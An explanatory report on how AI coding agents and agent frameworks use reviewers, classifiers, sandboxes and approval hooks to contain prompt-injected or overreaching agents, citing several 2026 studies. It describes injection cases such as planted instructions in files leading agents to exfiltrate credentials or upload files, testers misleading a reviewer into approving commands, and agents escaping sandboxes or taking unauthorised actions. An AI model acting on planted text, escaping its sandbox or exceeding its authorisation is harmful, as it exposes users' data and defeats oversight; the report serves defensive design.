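With Auto-review, a second agent reviews Codex's requests to leave the sandbox instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer considers requests to run a command outside the sandbox, reach a blocked network address, edit files elsewhere on the computer, or visit a new website in the browser. It also considers calls to MCP tools that require approval. Requests to control a desktop application still go to the user. Turning on Auto-review does not give Codex any additional permissions.

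Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how the sandbox and the reviewer divide the work with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

The reviewer receives more than Claude Code's classifier does. Its input includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. In the invoice example, it might detect that the accountant's address came from the supplier's PDF, which Claude Code's classifier never receives. But the planted text can then also reach the reviewer and may influence its decision. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers found ways to mislead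 the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of check ever to provide a guarantee.

In April 2026 tests by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic actions in which the agent had overreached. It refused 99.3% of actions that followed from a prompt injection, counting only those that ran an attacker's code, revealed secrets or uploaded data. With destructive deletions and tampering included, the rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed, though a user whose records an attacker has altered might not. The 99.3% figure is therefore best quoted with a note that it excludes destructive deletions and tampering.

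When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives instructions not to seek the same result another way. OpenAI ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. This is a firmer stop than Claude Code currently makes in unattended runs. The user can allow a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer examines it again and can still refuse.

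As with auto mode, the published rates may not describe the current product. The reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking in April. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex, reports that in August OpenAI released a version of Codex whose only change was safer Auto-review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities.

### When the user has not said what is allowed

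Anthropic and OpenAI used different test sets, so their error rates can't show whose checker is better. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran both companies' products and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the 128 ambiguous tasks from the earlier independent test. They recorded each action the agents proposed and whether the product's checker approved it.

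Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93%). These rates are not directly comparable because each checker judged a different set of actions. In the test, Codex's checker also reviewed state-changing commands inside the sandbox, which run without review by default. No checker blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Codex's blocked 7% of unauthorised actions and 10% of authorised ones.

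Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent had broken appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. A user might have asked the agent to delete old files without saying that it should leave colleagues' files alone. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence that stated the permitted owner, environment and part of the system, and submitted the same actions again, the checkers did far better:

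| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the full tasks with these sentences in the request, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be.

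A stronger checker did not make up for missing instructions. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex's recorded requests to a stronger OpenAI model, it missed 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, while the default model missed 77. That makes sense if the checker has no way of knowing the rule. By contrast, Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risk and understanding what users wanted.

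The experiment also measured how often models miss unauthorised actions when they can't see tool results, as in Anthropic's design. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner's name appears in an earlier result. Yang and colleagues tried several models in a common version of the checking procedure. With the limits stated but no tool results, the models missed 60% of the unauthorised cancellations. With the results added, they missed 4%. None of those results contained planted text, so the experiment did not measure how much safety Anthropic's design gains by withholding them.

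Codex's reviewer rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Even when the limits were stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible. This fits the principle in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* that low-risk everyday actions should meet no friction. It also means that the reviewer may let Codex break an explicit limit in the user's request if it judges that doing so would cause little harm.

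Verdicts also varied between runs. Claude Code's default checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three rounds with the original requests. A single block or approval is therefore weak evidence of what the checker will do next time.

All the unauthorised actions in this study came from agents trying to help, so it does not measure protection against an attacker. Clear limits should still help against one, because they give the checker something definite to compare a strange action with. For example, a bookkeeper could ask for a summary of the invoice and tell the agent to send nothing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier treats such a statement as a reason to block, but the statement can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. A deny rule in the settings remains in force after the conversation is condensed.

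### Actions that never reach a check

Vendors deliberately leave some gaps in coverage and document them. Claude Code allows edits to project files without review, and Codex does not review actions inside its sandbox. In Claude Code's optional Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once, before it runs, but does not review the individual calls.

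Other gaps are mistakes. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-source agents with malicious "skills", which are installable packages of instructions and code that an agent loads when a task seems to need them. They first traced how text from a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or changing a file. They then ran the agents and counted only cases where a harmful effect occurred. With permissive settings, they confirmed 104 vulnerabilities.

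Approval settings in eight of the agents could apply to 89 of the 104 attacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made these settings as strict as an unattended run allowed and repeated the 89 attacks, and 31 still worked. Some operations ran through code that never checked the approval policy. In other cases, the agent checked the policy, but the policy did not cover the operation. A user could therefore choose the strictest setting and see it work on ordinary commands, but still have no protection for some other operations.

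The failed attacks show that approval can work where the program applies it. The study is a limited estimate of everyday risk because all the agents ran on one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the attacker needed the user to install the skill. A model more resistant to planted instructions might have refused some of the requests. But ordinary skills use the same routes, so a malicious skill taking one would look less unusual. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran 633 real skills, a quarter of the 2,963 test runs passed through a route they had shown to be vulnerable, though these runs were not attacks.

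Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, found a related weakness by reading the code of 40 popular open-source agents. They examined 496 places where a program calls a model and uses its reply, and separately determined what the program should check and what it did check. The program made some check both before and after the call at 82% of these places, but only 5.3% met every requirement that Weng and colleagues considered necessary.

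Codewhale, a coding agent, runs some of the code in a model's reply without approval or a sandbox, although its documentation describes the feature as sandboxed. The program checks whether the reply contains code, but not whether anyone has approved running it. Weng and colleagues tested 60 possible security failures of this general kind and triggered 38. A small change to the surrounding program stopped the attack in all 38. These are ordinary software faults that developers can fix without waiting for a better model.

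### When the check itself fails

A classifier can time out, lose its connection or return a reply that the software cannot read. The software then has to treat the missing verdict as a refusal (failing closed) or as permission (failing open). If the check fails open, an outage, or an attacker who can cause one, removes the protection without changing any setting.

Claude Code mostly fails closed. According to Anthropic, it refuses an action if the classifier's answer makes no sense, if a separate safety system blocks the classifier's own request, or if Anthropic's server returns no verdict. When the server does not review a session at all, Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), another post on the blog about Codex, reports that Codex also refuses an action when its reviewer times out. OpenAI tells the agent that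 a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe, so the agent may try again.

Claude Code fails open at one point, the final review of a subagent's work. A subagent is a second agent that does part of the main agent's work, and it may read a hostile page while doing so. The classifier checks the task before the subagent starts, each action that needs review while the subagent works, and the subagent's work and final report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable for that last review, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. If the review finds a problem, Claude Code delivers the report with a warning.

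Planted text that has reached a subagent can therefore reach the main agent with only a warning attached. Whether the main agent heeds the warning depends on the model. The main agent's later actions still go through the usual checks, so the immediate danger is in what those checks do not cover, such as an edit to a project file or a false figure in the answer to the user.

Users can also make a check fail open. Before running a command, Claude Code checks whether it would delete critical folders, and normally asks the user or refuses if it can't interpret the command well enough to rule that out. Since v2.1.311, users in the mode that bypasses permissions have been able to turn this protection off. Commands that Claude Code can't fully interpret then run too. Anthropic advises using the option only in an isolated environment whose contents the user can do without.

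Failing closed can also block legitimate actions. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual checker with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the number of missed out-of-scope actions fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. This was because the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treated each refusal as a block, not because the model judged the actions better. In a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134. Few people would keep using a checker that blocked more than half of what they had asked for, and the quickest way to avoid it is to switch to the mode that checks almost nothing.

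## Sandboxes and limits on what a hijacked agent can reach

A sandbox's limits hold even when the model has followed an injected instruction. Unlike an action classifier or a person at an approval prompt, a sandbox doesn't need to recognise a harmful tool call to restrict it.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's request had no mismatch to detect. Blocking the outside connection or Claude's access to the credentials file would have stopped the theft whatever the model did.

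### What a sandbox restricts

In both Codex and Claude Code, the sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex commands can by default read files almost anywhere on the computer but write only in the working folder. Claude Code's sandbox, which users have to turn on, works similarly. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that sandboxed commands can read most of the machine, including files that hold login keys, unless the user blocks those locations. An injected command could still read the bookkeeper's customer list, and only the network limit would keep it from sending the list away.

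Some files in the working folder also need protection because they control what the agent does later. In OpenAI's Windows design, commands can write anywhere in the folder except to the version-control records and the agent's settings.

The limits also apply to every program that a command starts, so even one that a broad allow rule lets through cannot write outside the permitted folders or open a blocked connection. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, also gives the programs inside it their own list of running processes and prevents them from inspecting or interfering with those on the user's real system.

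Claude Code's sandbox sends network connections through a proxy that checks each address against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and the permission mode determines what happens when a command tries to reach an address that isn't on it. For internal use, OpenAI gives Codex a list of expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A network limit also has to be hard to bypass. Wiesen's first Windows prototype blocked traffic by changing settings that most programs check before they connect, but a program that did not check them could still reach the internet. The prototype would have passed a casual test with ordinary tools, but it offered little protection against hostile code. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account and uses the system firewall to block that account's outgoing traffic.

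Keeping credentials outside the sandbox limits what an attacker can steal. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store. The virtual machine where the agent's code runs gets a token with fewer permissions that lasts for one session and that Anthropic can revoke separately. Claude Code's sandbox protects credentials less by default, because commands inherit Claude Code's environment variables, including any secrets in them.

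McKerchar describes a way to let an agent use a credential without holding it. The agent asks for a tool by name, and a separate process adds the credential, makes the request and returns the result. If the agent writes the request itself, however, a hijacked agent could have the process send the credential to an attacker's server. McKerchar therefore recommends fixed tools for the most sensitive services, so that the agent chooses only the tool and a few values. The agent then can't try a service until someone has written a tool for it.

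### What a sandbox cannot stop

A sandbox has to allow whatever access the task needs, and a hijacked agent can misuse all of it. As McKerchar points out, an agent that legitimately holds secrets and has internet access can leak them from inside a sandbox. If the bookkeeper has the agent email clients about their invoices, it needs the mailbox, the client records and permission to send. The same access would let a hijacked agent send those records to a stranger.

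Claude Cowork had this problem with its list of allowed domains. The list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload other files from the user's folder to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token.

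Anthropic now treats an allowed domain as permission to use every function available there. On that view, even a short allowlist can permit too much, because adding a file-sharing site allows uploads to anyone's account there, not just the user's.

Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for files and web pages follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading the customer list therefore doesn't stop Claude Code's own file-reading tool from reading it. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, its sandbox covers reading and editing files as well as running commands when the user turns it on. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of running an MCP server in Codex's sandbox, which could close part of the gap for connectors on the user's own computer.

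Some sandboxes allow exceptions. Claude Code can ask to run a command outside the sandbox, unless a strict setting turns this off. Anthropic acknowledges that persuasive injected text or a tired user can lead to such an exception. OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for the sandbox and the approval policy. A user can keep the sandbox and choose a policy that never stops for approval, or choose a full-access mode that removes the file and network limits. Both options reduce interruptions, but an injected command can reach the whole computer only in full-access mode.

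Damage inside the boundary can also outlast the session. A hijacked agent can alter any file it is allowed to edit, including notes or instructions it will read next time. Anthropic expects this to become a bigger problem as agents keep more memory between sessions, because planted text in memory is loaded again every time the agent starts.

McKerchar mentions agents that found a way out of a sandbox when they could not finish their task inside it, and Anthropic has seen its own models do this. In the failures Anthropic describes across its products, however, the established isolation software held, and the weak points were in components the company had built around it.

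### A test of four open-source agents

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues, at TU Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, tested these limits in four open-source agents. All four are general assistants that people run on their own machines, connect to messaging services, and extend with skills from third parties. The researchers divided such agents into four types and chose the most popular project of each on the code-sharing site GitHub:

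- OpenClaw, the original, offers many features and has no sandbox by default.
- IronClaw is a rewrite with security as its main aim. It runs many of its tools in small sandboxes that can reach only the workspace and a list of allowed addresses.
- Nanobot has a deliberately small core, which makes its code easier to review.
- NemoClaw, from the chipmaker Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container with restricted files and network access.

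Each agent had its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to the same clean state before every test. A monitor attached to the kernel, the core of the operating system, recorded events such as file changes and network connections, including those from programs or containers that the agent started. The researchers could therefore tell whether an action had taken place without relying on the agent's account of it.

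The main model was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download. Pirch and colleagues used recommended default settings where possible. They tried each of 16 attacks up to three times and counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked. The table groups the attacks by what they targeted. Each cell gives the number that succeeded out of those that applied to the agent.

| Target | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
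|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent's code and settings, and secrets on the machine | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
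| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The third row is the study's best evidence that sandboxes work. OpenClaw failed all five tests in that row, while the three agents with sandboxes together failed only two of 15. Both failures came from small mistakes, which exposed IronClaw's settings in one case and NemoClaw's standing instructions in the other.

NemoClaw's total shows how much a sandbox can leave unprotected. Running the whole agent in a container protected the host computer fairly well, but the users' conversations, the skills and the agent's memory shared that container, and every attack on the separation between them succeeded. NemoClaw was the only agent to block requests to arbitrary web addresses, but it still sent messages to people it had no reason to contact.

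Pirch and colleagues found that none of the four agent designs prevented unauthorized messages or stopped one user from obtaining a secret that another user had told the agent. This is probably the most important finding for a family or team that shares an agent, because a stronger sandbox around the agent would not fix either problem.

IronClaw and Nanobot each failed seven tests, but IronClaw failed a larger share of the tests that applied to it. Four of the 16 attacks did not apply, mostly because IronClaw lacked the features they used. The researchers tested Nanobot with its sandbox on, as the project recommends, but its developers leave the sandbox off by default so that the program works the same way on every operating system. A default installation therefore lacks the protection behind Nanobot's perfect score in the third row.

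The study provides less evidence about hidden text in documents than its totals might suggest. Eleven of the attacks began with a message from another person allowed to message the agent. The researchers classed the other five as attacks through skills, though in one of these the agent read a file containing an instruction to run a command. That attack is the closest to the invoice example, and it worked on every agent except IronClaw. An agent that only its user can message would not be exposed to most of the attacks in the form tested. Planted text could contain instructions for many of the same actions, but the study did not measure how often a model would follow them.

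The choice of model also matters more than Pirch and colleagues' conclusion implies. They repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models and concluded that the model made little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. That fits IronClaw, where six attacks still worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But with GPT-5.5 on OpenClaw, only five of the 16 attacks worked, and all five in the table's third row failed even without a sandbox to stop them. The finding that OpenClaw failed every test therefore applies only to OpenClaw with one cooperative model. A determined attacker might still do better against GPT-5.5, because the researchers had not adapted the attacks to it.

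A model's refusal is also a weaker protection than an access limit enforced by software. When IronClaw ran on GPT-5.5, the software let it retrieve another user's secret, which stayed private because the model gave the attacker only a redacted version.

### OpenClaw since May 2026

Pirch and colleagues tested an OpenClaw version from April. The sandbox was still off by default in June, according to the documentation for version 2026.6.9. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, added a sandbox for untrusted code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, reports that this sandbox was also off by default. Version 2.0 also added a local store that kept passwords and other secrets unencrypted on disk.

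Version 2.0 also introduced shared cloud sessions, according to *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026). The lack of separation between users matters more if more people share one agent.

OpenClaw has fixed other security problems. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) describes a review by the security company Trail of Bits that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity. In some, a permission did not carry over correctly through a multi-step request, and in others, the program checked one thing and then acted on another. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fixed all the vulnerabilities OpenClaw could act on. Some of the 16 attacks may therefore fail on a current version, but these fixes did not turn the sandbox on.

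A hands-on test from October, summarised in ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), suggests that the default had not changed by version 2026.9.3. OpenClaw's own security audit warned that sandboxing was disabled, and the agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace. The test used one person's installation and a very small model, so it can't show how often an agent would do such things unprompted. The audit warning is more useful because it reports the setting directly. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, a summary of the next month's release, lists new features for skills, connectors and backups but no change to the sandbox.

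Users who want OpenClaw's sandbox can choose "all", which covers every session, or "non-main", which covers group and channel conversations but leaves the main conversation on the user's own system. In "non-main" mode, the sandbox doesn't protect a user who asks for a summary of an invoice in the main conversation. By default, each sandboxed session has its own container, but another setting puts them all in one.

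OpenClaw's default container software is Docker. If the Docker setup script cannot finish preparing the sandbox, it sets the sandbox mode back to "off", according to OpenClaw. A person who asked for a sandbox can therefore end up without one, so the mode is worth checking again after installation.

### Local sandboxes, virtual machines and cloud containers

A coding agent's local sandbox uses features of the operating system, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. It starts quickly and lets the agent work directly on the user's files with the user's own tools. But the agent's commands can usually see much of the computer, and they share a kernel with everything else on it, so a kernel flaw could let a command escape the sandbox.

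In a cloud container, the agent's code runs on the vendor's servers. For example, when Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat product, its files last for one session and it cannot access the user's computer. If the bookkeeper uploads only the supplier's invoice, the code cannot read the customer list, which is still on the bookkeeper's computer. A local sandbox with default settings would let a command read the list and would rely on the network limit to stop the command from sending it out.

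McKerchar recommends cloud environments over local sandboxes when both are available, because they separate processes and files more strongly and need less configuration. This is sound advice for a task that needs only a few files. A cloud environment helps less once the bookkeeper connects it to the firm's mailbox or shared drive, because the agent can then reach data through the connector that it could not reach on the computer. Cloud environments are also less convenient for work that depends on programs or databases on the user's machine.

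Claude Cowork's local virtual machine lies between the two. It has its own kernel and can reach only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. The user can make files read-only or let the agent edit but not delete them. Anthropic chose this design because office workers often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so a product for them should not rely on them to approve exceptions.

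### Why products leave sandboxing off

Compatibility is the clearest reason for leaving sandboxes off by default. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, so turning it on for everyone would break the program on Windows and macOS. Claude Code has no sandbox for commands that run directly on Windows, so users there have to install a Linux environment to get one. In September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox either, and its Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access.

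Windows had isolation tools, but none suited a coding agent. One was designed for apps whose needs are known in advance, while a coding agent may run any program a developer uses. Another created a disposable desktop separate from the user's real files, and was missing from the Home editions of Windows. A third would have let other low-trust programs write to the user's project. OpenAI built its own sandbox instead. Setup requires administrator rights, two new user accounts, firewall rules and changes to file permissions. An employee without administrator rights would need help from the IT department before starting.

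Sandboxes also interrupt normal work. Developers often need to download packages or fetch code, and a blocked network stops both until someone approves the connection or adds the address to an allowlist. McKerchar warns that maintaining allowlists for many agents takes real effort, and that network controls can fail in ways that are hard to trace.

Anthropic ran into similar trouble with Claude Cowork. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if that failed to start, the agent could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the part that talks to the model outside and kept code execution inside, a change it says had little effect on security. It also moved local MCP servers out, because some needed access to other programs on the computer and updates to the virtual machine kept breaking others. Those servers now run like any other software the user installs, so the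 sandbox no longer limits them.

Many companies use software to monitor employees' computers for suspicious behaviour. They may also object to the virtual machine because this software cannot see inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

A sandbox is still practical as a default, since Codex has one. It can also make an agent less annoying to use. When Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could do more inside the boundary without asking. Setup is also getting easier. In November, Willison released prototype tools that run every command from Claude Code or Codex in a Linux sandbox, with access to only the folders and network addresses the user allows (*External sandboxes for coding agents*, 2026). The simplest version takes two commands to try.

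Anthropic's own reasoning strongly supports changing Claude Code's default. In May 2026, the company described auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", and said it was meant to compensate where sandbox limits were unavailable. Those limits are available on macOS and Linux, but Claude Code now starts with auto mode on and the sandbox off.

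## What agent frameworks leave to the developer

OpenAI's Codex, a finished product, runs shell commands by default in a sandbox with no network access. Developers who use OpenAI's Agents SDK have to decide on such protections themselves. The SDK is an agent framework, a software library that supplies the agent loop and a way to connect tools to it. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, applications that use the SDK do not automatically inherit Codex's Auto-review, so their developers have to add review and enforcement.

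Suppose the bookkeeper's firm wants its own invoice assistant. A developer writes one function that reads a PDF and another that sends an email, and registers both as tools. In most frameworks, that is enough for the assistant to email any address the model chooses. What else the developer adds determines whether a person has to approve the email, whether anything scans the PDF, and where the assistant's code runs. Two products that use the same framework can therefore have very different defaults.

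### Which tools an agent has, and which calls it may make

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused controls. Capability gating limits which tools an agent has, while per-call authorization determines whether the agent may make a particular call with the recipient, amount or file the model has chosen. Giving the invoice assistant only two tools is capability gating, and it doesn't stop the assistant from emailing a stranger.

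Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read the public code of LlamaIndex, LangChain and its companion library LangGraph, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All let the developer choose the agent's tools, but none checks the values in each call against a set of rules unless the developer adds such a check.

In LangGraph, the model supplies a tool's name and input values. LangGraph finds the tool, usually checks that the values have the right form, and runs the tool's code. An attacker's email address passes this check if it is well formed. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" result to the model but raises no security event. Developers who want to detect a hijacked agent this way have to log those calls separately.

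The gap matters most in the Stripe toolkit because its tools move money. A developer can limit which actions the toolkit offers and what its Stripe key permits. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, customer or payment the model supplies. A developer who lets an agent issue refunds would need a separate check on each refund's amount and recipient. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's own remote MCP server, which may have further checks.

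To show the effect, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a scripted tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a mock payment system. LangChain carried it out, and a companion test on LlamaIndex showed the same gap. The script stood in for a hijacked model, so the demonstration does not measure how often a real model would make the call. Mellafe Zuvic also publishes an open-source tool that fills the gap, and so has some interest in finding one. But vendors describe similar defaults. Microsoft states that its Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen, runs all tools without user approval by default. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* describes the same default.

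### The August 2026 gap analysis

A second audit covers more frameworks and asks for much more from them. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority that a person gave it. They consider four threats:

- The agent misuses access that it legitimately holds.
- An attacker steals an access token, the credential an agent presents to a service, and uses it elsewhere.
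- Planted text leads the agent to use permissions that its task does not need.
- An attacker takes over a subagent that has more access than its part of the work requires.

They derive eight requirements from these. For example, permissions should only get narrower when one agent delegates to another, credentials should expire quickly, and software outside the model should decide whether each call may run.

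The researchers ran LangGraph 1.2.10 with a scripted agent in place of a model. They read the code that runs tools in CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, and the July 2026 authorization specification of MCP, a protocol rather than a framework. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen were open to all four threats by default and met none of the eight requirements. MCP was open to three threats and had partial protection against stolen tokens.

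Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls what agents may do. Their paper also presents their own authorization system, which blocked all four threats in their tests. Their commercial interest is a reason to look closely at which requirements they chose. A company's identity system normally handles several of these, such as replacing keys regularly and tying a token to one machine, so an agent library that lacks them is not necessarily defective. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

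The more important finding is that a hijacked agent's calls run unless the developer adds a control. The two audits found this independently in LangGraph. The evidence for CrewAI and AutoGen comes from reading their code, which is reasonable evidence of what the frameworks contain but would not reveal every difference in how they behave.

### What MCP's authorization rules cover

MCP bases its authorization on OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that lets people give one application access to their account at another. The agent application obtains an access token and sends it to the MCP server, which checks the token without involving the model. Each token is valid for one named server, so an attacker who steals a token for a firm's calendar server can't use it at the firm's email server.

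These rules do little to protect the invoice assistant. If planted text leads the assistant to send the customer list through the email server, the assistant presents a valid token and the server accepts the request. The token shows that the assistant may use the email server, but not whether the user or the PDF prompted this email. The specification also does not narrow permissions when the assistant passes work to a subagent.

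How much MCP covers is less certain, because two of Dantuluri and Sundi's tables conflict. One lists partial support for replacing keys and revoking access, and none for audit records. The other lists partial support for audit records, and none for replacing keys and revoking access. Both tables show that MCP supports short-lived tokens and does not narrow permissions between agents.

MCP servers often fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. A developer who connects an agent to an MCP server therefore has to check that server's authentication.

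### Adding approval

LangChain's approval feature is middleware, code that the developer inserts between the model and the tools. According to LangChain, the developer lists the tools that need approval, and the agent pauses when the model calls one of them. A tool that is not on the list runs immediately, so a developer who later adds an email tool must also update the list. The application must also save the agent's state so that the agent can resume after the pause.

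Since version 1.3.3, LangChain developers can set a condition for when a tool call needs approval. An email tool, for example, might pause only for recipients outside the firm. LangChain evaluates the condition again when the agent resumes, and if the call no longer needs approval, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it. A condition that depended on the time of day could let a rejected email go out. LangChain warns developers that the condition must give the same result both times, but if a developer missed the warning, the approval screen would still appear to work.

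In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the developer marks individual tools as needing approval, and the run pauses until the application approves or rejects the call. The developer can also write automatic checks, called guardrails. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. Checks placed only there would not cover an email that a second agent sends partway through the run. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

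Microsoft's Agent Framework also sets approval for each function. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* includes sample code for a weather tool that runs without approval. According to a comment in the code, this keeps the sample short, and developers should require approval in production. A developer who copies the code and overlooks the comment gets a tool that runs without approval.

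In AutoGen, a human reviewer joins the conversation as if they were another agent, according to *How Agent Frameworks Solve Human-in-the-Loop* (Rao, 2026), a comparison of six frameworks. In Rao's example, the assistant asks for confirmation before it touches files because its standing instructions require it. The user can then object, but planted text could lead the model to skip the question, so this protection is much weaker than a pause that the software enforces.

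Rao describes a CrewAI callback that reports each step but cannot stop it, and a review in which a person comments on a task's output. The review comes after the agent has finished, so a reviewer could find out that the assistant had emailed the customer list but could not prevent it. Rao's comparison leaves out hooks, which are more useful. According to CrewAI, developers can write these functions to run before a tool call and block it or ask a person at the terminal.

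A CrewAI hook blocks a tool call only if it does so explicitly. If the hook fails with an unexpected error, CrewAI ignores the error and lets the call proceed, so that a faulty hook cannot crash the whole run. This is sensible for a hook that counts tool calls, but a hook that checks email recipients would let an email through if it failed on an address in an unexpected format. CrewAI documents this behavior and tells developers to use its abort signal to stop a run, but they still have to write the hook so that unexpected errors also trigger the signal.

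### Where generated code runs

CrewAI used to have a tool that let agents run code they had written, normally in a Docker container. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) reports that when the tool could not reach Docker, it switched to a weaker sandbox inside Python, which the generated code could escape. If a developer had given an agent this tool, a prompt injection could therefore lead to an attacker's code running on the machine.

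CrewAI replied that its documentation described the fallback, and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. It also acknowledged that users might expect Docker's protection throughout and not notice the fallback. By May 2026 CrewAI had removed the tool. Its *Code Interpreter* now directs developers to two outside services, E2B and Modal, and its *E2B Sandbox Tools* describes ready-made tools that run code in virtual machines on E2B's servers. Both services keep generated code off the developer's machine, but the developer now has to choose one and set it up.

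*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) reports that AutoGen has built-in Docker sandboxing. Like the products' sandboxes, a container for generated code would not restrict a separate email tool.

### Checking what tools return

OpenAI, CrewAI and Microsoft describe ways to check tool results but leave developers to set them up. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, developers can attach a guardrail that examines what a tool returns. A CrewAI hook can replace a result before the agent receives it. Microsoft advises developers to treat all tool results as untrusted.

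Microsoft has also added a feature to Agent Framework that does not depend on recognizing an attack. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) describes labels that record whether content is trusted and whether it is private. The developer labels each source, and the framework carries the labels through later tool calls. In the invoice assistant, the developer could label the PDF untrusted and set the email tool to refuse any call once untrusted content has entered the conversation.

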